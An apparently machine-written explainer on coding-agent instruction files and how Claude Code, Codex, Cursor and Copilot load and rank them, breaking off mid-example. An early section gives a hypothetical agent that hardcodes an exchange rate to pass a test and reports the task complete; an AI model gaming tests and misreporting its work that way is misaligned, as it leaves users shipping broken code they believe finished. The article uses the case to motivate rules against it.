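# Agent instruction files and the spread of rules against placeholders, mocks and hardcoding

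## What are agent instruction files, and what is an anti-placeholder rule?

An agent instruction file is a text file of standing instructions that an AI coding tool reads automatically whenever it works on a software project. The main examples are CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, the Cursor code editor's rule files, and GitHub Copilot's `copilot-instructions.md`. Developers use them to record the commands that build and test a project, the style its code should follow, and things the tool should not do. Many of these files contain an anti-placeholder rule, which forbids the tool from leaving unfinished functions, invented data or fixed answers where working code belongs. Developers often copy the wording of this rule from another project.

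### Coding agents and the text they work from

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), the company's agent, Claude Code, can search a project's code, edit files, write and run tests, and push the result to GitHub, where many developers keep their projects. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a loop in which the agent interprets the user's goal, splits it into smaller steps, picks a tool for each step and adjusts the plan as it goes. The loop can run for a while without human intervention. *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's launch post for its own agent, put a typical task at between 1 and 30 minutes. A person who hands over half an hour of work may read little more than the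 agent's closing message, though they would probably read a single function they had asked a chatbot to write.

The model can consider only the text that fits in its context window at one time, including the conversation, any code the agent has read, the output of its commands, and the instruction files. Engineers measure the window's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI tested codex-1, the model behind the first Codex, with up to 192,000 tokens. Instruction files use up part of the window in every session. In *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation page for CLAUDE.md, Anthropic advises developers to keep each file under 200 lines, because a longer one takes up more of the window and lowers adherence (how often an agent's work complies with a given instruction).

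The system prompt is the set of instructions that a tool's maker places before the user's first message. OpenAI published the one for codex-1. Much of it covers routine matters, such as requiring the agent to wait for its commands to finish and to commit its changes, which means saving them in the project's recorded history. It also requires the agent to obey AGENTS.md files for every file it touches and to run any checks they list, even when it has only edited the documentation. An instruction file therefore gets part of its force from the system prompt, where the toolmaker has already instructed the model to follow the developer's rules.

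### Why a model needs standing instructions

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. Cursor's *Project Rules* explains that the model has no memory between responses, so Cursor puts the text of the rules at the start of the context each time. Claude Code sessions also begin with a fresh context window. Without an instruction file, a developer who explained on Monday that the project installs its Python packages with Poetry rather than pip would have to explain it again on Tuesday. GitHub (2025) includes this same fact in its sample content for Copilot's file. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) notes that an instruction typed into the conversation affects the current exchange, while a prompt file shapes every interaction within the project.

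Most of the content is mundane. *Context is all you need* (Conery and Holland, 2025), a post on the blog of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, gives a sample file for a task-management web application. The file specifies the database, two-space indentation and single quotes. With the file in place, Conery and Holland typed only "tail recursion" into Copilot's chat and got an answer in the format they had specified. This vendor demonstration includes no measurements, but it shows what developers hope to gain.

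Prohibitions enter these files another way, as responses to an agent's mistakes. Anthropic suggests adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review shows that Claude lacked information it needed about the project. The VS Code documentation similarly recommends starting with one convention that the agent repeatedly misses. A file that grows this way is partly a record of past annoyances, and a developer whose agent keeps faking results has an obvious reason to add a rule against it.

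Recent versions of Claude Code also keep notes between sessions. The model writes these notes for itself, recording things like build commands and preferences it has picked up from corrections, and Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into each session. Anthropic still intends rules to go in the file that the developer writes.

Neither kind of text binds the agent. Anthropic describes both as context rather than enforced configuration, and according to VS Code's documentation, instructions do not guarantee compliance or replace tests and code review. A developer who needs to guarantee that an action is blocked has to use something outside the model, such as a hook, a script that the agent's program runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output.

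### The formats and their dates

The oldest of the common formats is Cursor's `.cursorrules`, a single file in the top folder of a repository (a project's files and their history). Cursor introduced it in the changelog entry *Improved Copilot++ UX, New GPT-4 Model*. According to the entry, the model gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 had been available in Cursor for a couple of days, which places the launch in April 2024. Apart from one stray file from May 2023, the earliest of the 12,110 files that Sun and colleagues collected from GitHub also dates from that month, on 15 April. The format became common from mid-2024 onward.

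GitHub introduced Copilot's instruction file in stages. In September 2024, Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Experiments Boost AI Copilot Functionality* (2024) described its forerunner, an experimental setting that added a developer's instructions to every Copilot request that generated code. GitHub's *New from Universe 2024* (2024) then announced custom instructions for Copilot Chat in VS Code and Visual Studio, but didn't name a file. On 21 January 2025, GitHub extended `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, which already worked in both editors, to chat on its website as a public preview. Conery and Holland date general availability in VS Code to March 2025.

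By this time Cursor was moving away from its single file. According to its changelog, version 0.45 added `.cursor/rules`, a folder for several rule files from which the agent picks the relevant one. Rie (2025) wrote on the company's forum on 28 January 2025 that "we added project rules", and the forum post *Using the "project-rules" in 0.45.2* explained that they would eventually replace `.cursorrules`. The new files end in `.mdc` and contain ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) below a few lines of metadata, which can include a description and a path pattern. The pattern allows path-scoped rules, which load only when the agent works with matching files, such as those that end in `.py`.

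Sun and colleagues date the legacy status of the old format, `.cursorrules`, to February 2025. Cursor's documentation listed it as deprecated but still supported in September 2025, and in August 2026 Cursor still described it as a legacy file that "will be deprecated".

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025. The announcement does not mention CLAUDE.md, the agent's instruction file, so this date only approximates when the file was introduced.

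OpenAI described AGENTS.md on 16 May 2025, in the launch post for Codex, as a text file akin to README.md, the introduction that most projects already provide for human readers. OpenAI (2025) later gave August 2025 as the release date. Galster and colleagues date its adoption in Codex to May and the publication of its specification to August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* project page lists a first commit on 19 August 2025, which supports the later date for the open format. On 9 December 2025 OpenAI donated the format to the foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and which OpenAI co-founded with Anthropic and the payments company Block.

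Accounts of who created AGENTS.md differ slightly. OpenAI says it developed the format internally because Codex needed a predictable place to find a project's instructions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* website credits a joint effort by several toolmakers, including Cursor and the team behind Google's agent Jules. Both accounts could be true if the idea began at OpenAI and the later collaboration made it a common standard.

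AGENTS.md has no required fields, and the other formats require little more than plain text, so people can move a rule between projects or tools by copying and pasting it. A rule template is instruction text that someone publishes for others to copy, and a rule collection is a public repository or site that gathers such texts.

### The fault that the rule answers

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that converts dollars into euros at the live exchange rate. The project has a single test. Because the real rate moves all day, the test swaps the exchange-rate service for a stand-in that always answers 0.90, and then checks that 100 dollars become 90 euros. A correct function would look roughly like this:

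```python
def usd_to_eur(amount):
    rate = fetch_rate("USD", "EUR")   # contacts the exchange-rate service
    return amount * rate
```

The agent writes this instead:

```python
def usd_to_eur(amount):
    return amount * 0.90
```

The test passes because 100 times 0.90 is 90, whether or not the function contacts the service. The agent reports that the live converter is finished and, truthfully, that all tests pass. The user releases the converter, which gives correct answers only while the market rate is 0.90.

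The 0.90 in the agent's function is a hardcoded output, meaning a fixed answer in code that should compute or fetch it. It matches the value in a known test, as hardcoded outputs often do.

The test's stand-in for the exchange-rate service is a mock, which is fine in a test because mocks let it run without a network and give the same result every day. The same code becomes a fault if the agent moves it into the product, because customers would then be converting real money through a fake service.

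A stub is a function that exists but does not do its job. The agent would have left a stub if it had written a `refresh_rates` function that contacts nothing and always returns success. The categories overlap. For example, a `fetch_rate` function that only returns 0.90 is a stub with a hardcoded output.

A TODO comment is a note in the code that marks unfinished work, such as `# TODO: fetch the live rate`. Comments don't change what a program does, so putting this one above the agent's function wouldn't correct it, but anyone who opened the file would know the function was unfinished.

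Whether the user knows about the gap arguably matters more than which of these devices the agent used. Suppose the agent had ended by saying that it could not reach the exchange-rate service, that the converter uses a fixed rate of 0.90 for now, and that somebody must replace it before release. The code would be identical, but the gap would be disclosed, and the user could decide what to do about it. In the original story, the agent made a silent substitution, replacing a live rate with a fixed one and describing the task as complete. A TODO comment that the closing message leaves out falls somewhere between, since it informs only people who read the code.

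An agent can have a good reason for the gap. At launch, Codex worked in a sealed container with no internet access during a task, so it could not have fetched a live rate to test its function. OpenAI let users turn on internet access from 3 June 2025. Even without access, Codex could still have written the call to the service and reported that it had not been able to run it. OpenAI says Codex communicates uncertainty and test failures, but still calls it essential that users review all the code themselves. No test failed in the converter's case, so a report limited to test failures would leave out the fixed rate.

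A useful anti-placeholder rule has to cover the closing message as well as the code. The bare words "no placeholders" leave the agent to guess whether a mock in a test counts, and they offer no honest way out when part of the job is impossible. Anthropic recommends instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" in place of "Test your changes". Conery and Holland advise developers to state what the model should do instead of what it should not, although the substitute they propose for "don't do" is "avoid", which is barely more affirmative. A short rule along these lines would have forbidden what the agent did with the converter:

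```markdown
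## No silent placeholders
- Code outside `tests/` must fetch or compute its real values.
  Never return a fixed value in their place to make a test pass.
- Keep mocks inside `tests/`.
- If you cannot finish a part, make it raise an error there,
  and name the gap in your final message.
```

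## How does each coding agent find and load its instruction files?

An anti-placeholder rule can affect an agent's code only if it is in the context window when the agent writes that code. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot each search different places for instruction files. They load some files when a session starts and others only when the agent reaches a certain folder or type of file. If a developer saves a rule where the tool doesn't search, the agent works without it, often with no warning.

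### What Claude Code loads at launch

Anthropic lists four places for a CLAUDE.md file, and Claude Code loads them in this order:

- The managed file, which an organisation's IT department installs for everyone who uses a machine. On Linux it is `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`.
- The user file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, where `~` stands for the developer's home folder. It applies to every project that this person works on.
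- The project file, either `CLAUDE.md` in the project's top folder or `.claude/CLAUDE.md`. The team shares it along with the code.
- The local file, `CLAUDE.local.md`, for one person's notes on one project. The developer lists it in `.gitignore` to keep it out of the shared repository.

Claude Code also searches upward from the working directory, the folder where the developer starts the session. It reads `CLAUDE.md` and `CLAUDE.local.md` in that folder and in every folder above it, up to the root of the filesystem. In an example from Anthropic, a session started in `foo/bar/` loads `foo/CLAUDE.md` before `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`. Because the search continues past the edge of the repository, a developer who keeps twenty projects in one folder could put a single anti-placeholder rule in that folder's `CLAUDE.md` and have it load in all twenty.

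Claude Code joins these files end to end. A project file can add to a developer's personal file but cannot delete anything from it, so the model receives both even if they contradict each other. Claude Code sends the joined text as a user message after the system prompt. To put an instruction in the system prompt, a developer has to pass it with the `--append-system-prompt` option at launch, which suits scripts better than everyday use.

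In a monorepo, a single repository that holds many teams' projects, the upward search can pick up files unrelated to the task. The `claudeMdExcludes` setting skips files by path or pattern. It doesn't affect the managed file, but a developer who turns off CLAUDE.md loading for a session also loses the managed text. Anthropic therefore tells organisations to use the managed file for guidance and to put anything they must enforce in the program's settings.

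Claude Code loads each of these launch files in full if it is 4 MiB or smaller, and skips it otherwise. Few hand-written files would approach that size, so the advice to stay under 200 lines matters more in practice. Claude Code shows a warning at startup when a file exceeds the recommended length, or when several shorter files are too long combined.

Claude Code also removes block-level HTML comments (passages between `<!--` and `-->`) before loading a file. A team can use these comments to record why it added a rule without adding tokens to the model's context. The model won't receive a commented-out rule unless it later opens the file. The command `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch.

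### What Claude Code loads later

Claude Code loads instruction files in folders below the working directory when the agent first reads, writes or edits another file in the same folder, rather than at launch. In June 2026 Anthropic named only reading as a trigger. By November writing and editing also counted, as did viewing a file with a shell command such as `cat`.

This delay can matter for an anti-placeholder rule. Suppose `payments/CLAUDE.md` forbids fixed exchange rates, and the agent's first action in `payments/` is to write a new file. Claude Code detects that the agent has reached the folder only from that write, after the model has composed the code, so the rule can at best lead to a correction. A rule meant for the whole project is safer in the top-level file, which the model receives before it does anything.

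Files that load late also have a tighter size limit, which Anthropic introduced in version 2.1.309. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the limit is 40,000 characters per file. With a million-token window, it is 200,000 characters for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 150,000 for later models. If a file exceeds the limit, the agent receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest. The most important rules should go near the top because the agent may not read further.

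Late-loading files can drop out again in a long session. The `/compact` command replaces the conversation so far with a summary to free up space. Claude Code then re-reads the project's top-level CLAUDE.md from disk, but it reloads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent next touches a file in that subfolder. It does not reload rules that the developer only typed into the conversation, which Anthropic lists as one of the usual reasons an instruction seems to disappear after compaction.

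Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. Some subagents start without the project's instructions, so a developer who relies on a rule against placeholders may need to repeat it in those subagents' own instructions.

### Imports and path-scoped rules in Claude Code

A CLAUDE.md file can pull in other files with an `@` sign and a path:

```markdown
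See @README for an overview of the project.

- Unfinished code: @docs/no-placeholders.md
- My own habits: @~/.claude/my-preferences.md
```

Claude Code inserts the text of all three files. It resolves a relative path from the file that contains the import, so moving that file can break the link. Imported files can import others, up to four hops deep. If CLAUDE.md imports A, A imports B, B imports C and C imports D, Claude Code loads D but not the files D imports. Developers can mention a path without importing it by putting it in backticks.

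Imports let a team keep one copy of a rule and use it in several places. They don't save space in the context window, because the imported text loads along with the file that references it. A 600-line file split into three imports still adds 600 lines to the context.

The third import in the example points outside the project. The first time Claude Code finds external imports in a project, it lists the files and asks the developer to approve them, to protect against files that other people have committed to a shared repository. If the developer declines, the imports stay off and Claude Code does not ask again. Two colleagues with identical copies of a repository could therefore be working under different rules if one of them declined the imports.

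To save space, a developer can use path-scoped rules, which go in `.claude/rules/` as separate Markdown files. Claude Code finds every `.md` file in that folder, including those in its subfolders. A short block of metadata at the top of the file determines when the rule loads:

```markdown
---
paths:
  - "src/**/*.py"
---
- Compute or fetch every value. Never return a fixed one in its place.
```

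The pattern matches Python files at any depth inside `src/`. The rule enters the context window only when the agent works with such a file, so an agent that only edits tests never receives a ban that might keep it from using mocks. But once loaded, the rule remains in the conversation when the agent moves on to the tests, so its wording should still state which code it covers.

Claude Code loads a rule file without a `paths` field at launch, with the same priority as `.claude/CLAUDE.md`. Developers can also keep personal rules in `~/.claude/rules/`, which Claude Code loads before the project's rules.

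If Claude Code cannot parse a rule's metadata block, it ignores the metadata and loads the rule in every session. If the block parses but a pattern contains a stray square bracket, that pattern matches nothing, and a rule with no other pattern never loads. Claude Code also silently ignores any field other than `paths`. Cursor's equivalent field is `globs`, so if a developer renames a Cursor rule to end in `.md` and copies it into `.claude/rules/`, a rule that Cursor applied to one folder will load in every Claude Code session.

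Teams can share rule files between projects with symbolic links, which point to files or folders stored elsewhere. In September 2026 Anthropic described these links as loading normally. Its later documentation treats a link that leads outside the working directory like an external import, so the linked rules load only after approval and only if they have no `paths` field. Path-scoped rules shared this way would not load, and a team would have to copy them into each project.

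### How Claude Code came to read AGENTS.md

In June 2026, more than a year after OpenAI introduced AGENTS.md, Anthropic still told developers that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. A team that used both Claude Code and Codex therefore needed a separate CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and Anthropic suggested two ways to provide one without duplicating text.

One was an import. The team created a short CLAUDE.md, with room below the import for anything that concerned only Claude:

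```markdown
@AGENTS.md

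## Claude Code
Use plan mode for changes under `src/billing/`.
```

The other was a symbolic link, which made CLAUDE.md a second name for the same file:

```bash
ln -s AGENTS.md CLAUDE.md
```

The link was simpler but caused trouble on Windows, where creating one requires administrator rights or a developer setting. Git may also write a shared link to a Windows machine as an ordinary text file. CLAUDE.md then contains only the other file's name, and the agent receives none of the team's rules.

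Some teams wrote a sentence in CLAUDE.md asking Claude to read AGENTS.md. This was less reliable than either of the other methods, because the text of AGENTS.md was loaded only if Claude opened the file.

Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in projects with no CLAUDE.md in version 2.1.277, according to Anthropic (2026), whose changelog lists the change under 18 September. At first this did not work in some sessions, including those that ran through Amazon Bedrock or with telemetry (usage reporting) switched off. A change listed under 23 September extended support to these sessions.

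Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working directory or any folder above it. The developer's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, the managed file and the contents of `.claude/rules/` don't count, and they load alongside AGENTS.md. A developer who wants both kinds of file can change the "Project instructions" setting to `claude-md-and-agents-md`.

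Claude Code loads a subfolder's AGENTS.md when the agent opens a file in that subfolder with its Read tool, provided the subfolder has no CLAUDE.md. Imports also work inside AGENTS.md, but other tools may treat the `@` line as ordinary text.

Teams that already load AGENTS.md through an import or a symbolic link can leave that setup in place, because Anthropic promises that Claude won't read the text twice. But a hook that prints AGENTS.md at the start of each session now adds a second copy, so teams should remove the hook.

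### Codex

Codex reads its instruction files once, at the start of a run. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* calls the result an instruction chain, which Codex builds in two stages.

Codex first looks in the developer's personal folder, normally `~/.codex`, where it uses `AGENTS.override.md` if that file exists and has content, and `AGENTS.md` otherwise. It then finds the project root, usually the top folder of the Git repository, and walks down to the working directory. In each folder on that path it takes at most one file, trying `AGENTS.override.md` first, then `AGENTS.md`, then any alternative names the developer has listed in the configuration. Codex joins the files with blank lines between them, in order from the personal file to the one closest to the working directory.

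In Codex, an override file replaces only the AGENTS.md in its own folder, and files from higher folders still load. In OpenAI's sample repository, `services/payments/` contains both an AGENTS.md and an override. Codex ignores that AGENTS.md and loads the override, along with the AGENTS.md from the top of the repository. If the payments team had put its rule against placeholders in its own AGENTS.md and then added an override for an unrelated purpose, Codex would stop loading the rule.

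Claude Code never reads `AGENTS.override.md`. If the project had no CLAUDE.md, it would read the same folder's ordinary AGENTS.md, which Codex skips. Two developers on the payments team, one using each tool, would share the root file but work under different local rules. A team that uses both tools should probably avoid overrides in shared folders.

Codex also differs from Claude Code in how it handles folders below the starting point. Its search for instruction files ends at the working directory, so if a developer starts Codex at the top of the repository, the chain contains nothing from `payments/`. Codex builds the chain only once per run, so opening a file in `payments/` later should not add anything. The model may still find the rule, because the system prompt that OpenAI published for codex-1 told the agent to obey the AGENTS.md files that apply to each file it touches. Starting Codex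 in the right folder with `codex --cd services/payments` is more dependable, because it doesn't rely on the model to look for the file.

By default, Codex stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB (32,768 bytes). This is a lot of text for a single file, since 200 lines of 80 characters each take up only about half of it. The limit can become a problem in deep repositories, because Codex adds files from the top down and leaves out those closest to the work, which are usually the most specific to it. Developers can raise the limit with the `project_doc_max_bytes` setting.

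The list of alternative file names helps teams that already keep their rules under another name. OpenAI's example is `TEAM_GUIDE.md`, and a project set up for Claude Code could presumably list `CLAUDE.md`. Codex would then read that file in any folder that lacked an `AGENTS.md`. It would not follow Claude's `@` imports, since Codex treats instruction files as plain Markdown.

Codex combines settings files differently from instruction files. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that a repository can carry its own settings in `.codex/config.toml`, and that when two such files define the same setting, Codex uses the value from the file closest to the working directory. With AGENTS.md files, Codex keeps the text from every level. It ignores the project's `.codex/config.toml` settings until the user has marked the project as trusted.

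OpenAI suggests two ways to check which instructions Codex has loaded: asking it to summarise its current instructions, or looking in the session log. The log is better evidence, because the model writing the summary may be overlooking some of the rules.

### Cursor

Cursor loads rules according to how the developer has attached them. Its project rules are `.mdc` files in `.cursor/rules`, and by late 2025 each could work in one of four ways:

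- "Always Apply" puts the rule in every chat.
- "Apply to Specific Files" adds it when a file that matches the rule's path pattern comes into the conversation.
- "Apply Intelligently" shows the agent a short description and lets it decide whether to fetch the full text.
- "Apply Manually" loads the rule only when the developer types its name after an `@` sign.

Three metadata fields select between them:

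```markdown
---
description: Exchange rates in the payments code
globs: payments/**
alwaysApply: false
---
- Fetch every exchange rate live. Never write one into the code.
```

The rule would load in every chat, regardless of the pattern, if it set `alwaysApply: true`. If it had a description but no pattern, the agent would decide whether to load it.

"Apply Intelligently" is a poor fit for an anti-placeholder rule, because an agent about to fake a result would first have to recognise that the rule was relevant. It works better for reference material, such as the steps for adding a new database table, because the task makes it clear that the rule is relevant. "Apply Manually" has a similar weakness, since the developer has to remember to call up the rule, and typing it out would be nearly as easy.

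Subfolders can have their own `.cursor/rules` folders, whose rules attach when the agent works with nearby files. Cursor also reads AGENTS.md files at the top of the project and in subfolders, and combines a subfolder's file with those above it. Developers type personal rules into Cursor's settings instead of a text file. These rules apply to all of a developer's projects, but a colleague who copies the repository won't get them.

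Cursor's old single-file format, `.cursorrules`, has no metadata, so it can't limit a rule to certain paths. Cursor still supports it, but new projects have little reason to use it.

Cursor's advice on length is looser than Anthropic's. Cursor recommended keeping each rule under 500 lines and splitting longer ones into smaller files. Unlike using imports in Claude Code, splitting a Cursor rule can reduce how much the model has to read, because a developer can attach each file separately.

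### GitHub Copilot

Copilot's main instruction file is `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, which covers the whole repository. Copilot adds it to chat requests automatically. At least through 2025, Copilot in VS Code did not apply custom instructions to autocomplete, so a rule against placeholders would apply to the agent and chat but not to autocomplete suggestions.

For narrower rules, GitHub added path-specific files during 2025. They go in `.github/instructions/` and have names that end in `.instructions.md`. A field called `applyTo` holds the pattern:

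```markdown
---
applyTo: "payments/**"
---
- Fetch every exchange rate live. Never write one into the code.
```

When Copilot works on a matching file, it uses this rule together with the repository-wide file. In VS Code, a developer can also keep files of the same kind in their user profile, outside any project.

GitHub added support for AGENTS.md to its Copilot coding agent in August 2025. If a repository has several of these files, Copilot gives precedence to the one nearest the file it is working on. It may never load the others, in which case a rule in the top-level AGENTS.md would stop applying once the agent entered a folder with its own AGENTS.md. A rule meant to apply everywhere is safer in `copilot-instructions.md`. The coding agent could also use a CLAUDE.md at the top of the repository, so some projects written for Claude Code already work with Copilot.

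GitHub suggested keeping the repository-wide file to two pages or less. In late 2025, Copilot's code review feature read only the first 4,000 characters of an instruction file, so it could miss a rule against stubs at the bottom of a long file, even though the agent that wrote the code had received that rule.

### One repository in four tools

Suppose a developer works on an online shop with three rules. The team's rule for the whole project is "no stubs outside `tests/`". The payments folder has its own rule, "fetch every exchange rate live". The developer also has a personal rule for all projects, "list anything unfinished in your final message". In Claude Code's format, the files look like this:

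```text
~/.claude/CLAUDE.md        personal rule: list anything unfinished
shop/
├── CLAUDE.md              root rule: no stubs outside tests/
├── tests/
└── payments/
    ├── CLAUDE.md          payments rule: fetch rates live
    └── rates.py
```

For Codex, the developer puts the personal rule in `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`, the root rule in `shop/AGENTS.md` and the payments rule in `shop/payments/AGENTS.md`. In Cursor, the personal rule goes in the settings, the root rule becomes an "Always Apply" rule, and the payments rule has the pattern `payments/**`. For Copilot in VS Code, the personal rule goes in an instruction file in the user profile that applies to all files, the root rule goes in `copilot-instructions.md`, and the payments rule goes in a path-specific file.

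The developer starts each agent in `shop/` and asks it to fix a bug, and the agent opens `payments/rates.py`.

| Tool | Rules in context at launch | Rules in context after opening `payments/rates.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Personal, root | Personal, root, payments |
| Codex | Personal, root | Personal, root (payments only if the model opens the file itself) |
| Cursor | Personal, root | Personal, root, payments |
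| Copilot in VS Code | Personal, root | Personal, root, payments |

Codex can write a fixed exchange rate into `rates.py` without having received the rule against it. Starting Codex in `shop/payments/` solves this, because it then searches from the top of the repository down through both folders and collects all three rules. Claude Code would also load all three at launch if started there.

Small changes to the files can affect which rules Claude Code loads. Suppose the team keeps only the AGENTS.md files, with no CLAUDE.md in the project. Claude Code loads the personal rule and the root rule at launch as before, then adds the payments rule when it reads `rates.py`. The developer then moves the personal rule from the home folder to `shop/CLAUDE.local.md`. That file counts as a CLAUDE.md, so by default Claude Code stops reading the team's top-level AGENTS.md. The ban on stubs is no longer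 in the context window, even though the developer has added no rule that contradicts it. Because the local file stays out of the shared repository, colleagues would see nothing in the project to explain why this developer's agent had begun leaving stubs.

The table below compares the default behaviour of the four tools. The entries are as of November 2026 for Claude Code, May 2026 for Codex, and late 2025 for Cursor and Copilot. Some details for Cursor and Copilot may have changed since.

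| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main project file | `CLAUDE.md`, or `AGENTS.md` if there is no `CLAUDE.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `.mdc` files in `.cursor/rules`; also `AGENTS.md` | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`; also `AGENTS.md` |
| Personal rules | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, `CLAUDE.local.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | Text in Cursor's settings | Instruction files in the VS Code user profile |
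| Loaded at the start | Managed and personal files, then files from the filesystem root down to the working directory | Personal file, then files from the project root down to the working directory | Personal rules and "Always Apply" rules | Personal and repository-wide files |
| Loaded later | Files in subfolders; path-scoped rules | Nothing automatically | Rules that match a path, that the agent chooses, or that the developer names | Path-specific files that match |
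| How files combine | All joined | All joined, with at most one file per folder | All applicable rules joined | Repository-wide and matching files joined; nearest `AGENTS.md` takes precedence |
| Path patterns | `paths` | None | `globs` | `applyTo` |
| Size | Under 200 lines advised; skips launch files over 4 MiB and cuts long files that load later | 32 KiB for the whole chain | Under 500 lines per rule advised | About two pages advised; code review reads 4,000 characters |

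## Which instruction wins when two conflict?

The four tools join most of the instruction files they load, so a model can receive two rules that contradict each other. Priority can then refer to load order (the position of each text in the context window), stated precedence (which text the toolmaker says should prevail), or the rule the model actually follows. The model's behavior may match neither load order nor stated precedence, and only an experiment can show which rule it follows.

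Toolmakers disagree on whether earlier or later instructions take precedence. OpenAI expects later text to win in Codex, while Cursor gives precedence to the rules it applies earlier. So a developer may know where a rule sits in the context window but not whether that position helps the rule win.

### The order each toolmaker states

According to OpenAI, the files closest to the working directory override earlier guidance in Codex "because they appear later in the combined prompt". The model still receives the earlier text, so the override works only if the model gives the later text more weight. An `AGENTS.override.md` file is more dependable, because the model never receives the AGENTS.md it replaces.

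The FAQ on the AGENTS.md website has a rule for conflicts. Augment Code, which makes a coding agent, quoted it in September 2026: the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file wins, and "explicit user chat prompts override everything". A copy of the FAQ on Mintlify, a documentation host, includes the same rule. This is the plainest statement about direct requests in any of these sources, but each toolmaker still has to implement the rule. For example, when Codex edits a file below its working directory, it may not have loaded the closest AGENTS.md.

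During 2026, Anthropic changed its account of which instructions take precedence. In April, it told developers that more specific locations take precedence over broader ones, which would put a project's CLAUDE.md above a developer's personal one. By June, it had replaced that sentence with a description of load order, in which project instructions come after personal ones. In its advice on `.claude/rules/`, however, Anthropic still wrote as late as September that loading personal rules first gave project rules "higher priority". By November, it had removed that claim too, and stated that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either one.

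The software probably did not change when the wording did. In April, Anthropic already explained on the same page that Claude Code joins the files rather than letting one override another, and warned that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules. The November text fits that warning better. A team that arranged its files around the April sentence was relying on a statement that Anthropic has since withdrawn. None of these statements covers whether the files or the user's request takes priority.

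According to Cursor's documentation page *Rules*, Cursor merges all the rules that apply. If they conflict, Team Rules take precedence over project rules, which take precedence over the developer's own User Rules. Administrators on paid team plans write Team Rules in a web dashboard. For AGENTS.md files in subfolders, Cursor gives precedence to the more specific file. The page doesn't include the chat request in either order.

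An undated thread on Cursor's forum, *Rules Hierarchy in Cursor*, gives a different answer. A user named louis7 asked how the editor ranks user rules, project rules and the instructions for custom modes. Another member replied that there was no precedence, but said he had no insight into Cursor's internal workings. The thread is weak evidence of Cursor's policy, and it may describe an older version. louis7 also reported that changing the order of the rules, or making one too long, sometimes caused Cursor to ignore a rule entirely.

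For Copilot on its website, GitHub uses nearly the reverse of Cursor's order. Copilot receives all the instructions, but personal ones have the highest priority, followed by the repository's and then the organisation's. Among the repository's own files, path-specific instructions rank above `copilot-instructions.md`, which ranks above AGENTS.md.

Other versions of Copilot don't share this order. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* gives the highest priority to instructions that the developer enters in a Chat Instructions menu or pins to the conversation. For Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, GitHub "does not define a general precedence order" and advises developers to avoid conflicts. VS Code also warns against relying on a universal order, because how instructions combine depends on the harness, the program that runs the model. Choosing a Claude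 model in a Copilot session does not make Claude Code's rules apply.

### Context and enforcement

A stated order of precedence works only if the model follows it. Anthropic contrasts instruction files with settings, which Claude Code applies whatever the model decides. Suppose a company doesn't want the agent to edit the file that holds its payment credentials. If an administrator blocks the file with the `permissions.deny` setting, Claude Code refuses the edit. If the company only writes "do not edit this file" in CLAUDE.md, the edit goes through whenever the model ignores that instruction.

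A ban on mocks is hard to enforce through permission settings. These can block particular tools, commands and file paths, but they can't detect whether a class called `PaymentClient` charges a card or only simulates a charge. Most anti-placeholder rules therefore remain instructions in the agent's context, and a developer has to review the code to find out whether the agent followed them.

Cursor uses "enforce" in a narrower sense. When an administrator ticks "Enforce this rule" on a Team Rule, members cannot switch it off. This guarantees that the model receives the rule whenever it applies, but the model can still fail to follow it. Cursor warns that AI guidance should not be a company's only security control.

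### One conflict in each tool

Suppose a developer's personal file contains the rule "never use mocks", and the project file for an online shop contains "mock the payment service in unit tests". The developer then types, "Build a quick prototype of the checkout page."

The agent now has to decide whether to mock the payment service in the unit tests and whether to fake it in the prototype itself. The personal file forbids both. The project file requires the mock but has no rule for the prototype, for which the user only hinted that speed matters more than completeness.

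| Tool | Stated result for the unit tests | Stated place of the chat request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None; Claude may follow either file | None |
| Codex | Use the mock, because the project file overrides the personal one | First, if explicit, under the AGENTS.md format's rule |
| Cursor | Use the mock, because project rules outrank User Rules | None |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub's website | No mock, because personal instructions rank highest | None |
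| Copilot CLI | None | None |

In Claude Code, the model receives the personal ban, then the project's rule, then the request. It could then write tests with or without a mock, and either would be consistent with Anthropic's current documentation. The developer could move the ban to `CLAUDE.local.md`, which loads after the project file, but Anthropic doesn't promise that this would change the outcome.

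If a developer's personal instructions forbid mocks and the project's instructions allow them, Codex and Cursor should both follow the project's. OpenAI expects the project file to win because it comes after the personal file, while Cursor expects project rules to win because they come before User Rules. Copilot Chat on GitHub's website should follow the personal instructions and produce tests with no mock. A developer who moved between Cursor and the website could therefore get contradictory advice about the same test file without changing either rule.

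None of the toolmakers settles whether the prototype can use a fake payment service. Even the AGENTS.md format gives precedence only to explicit chat prompts, and "quick prototype" does not mention mocks. A model could take the word "prototype" as permission to fake the payments. It could also obey the personal ban and connect the page to the payment company's test system. Either reading seems reasonable, so the developer should make the choice in the request:

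```text
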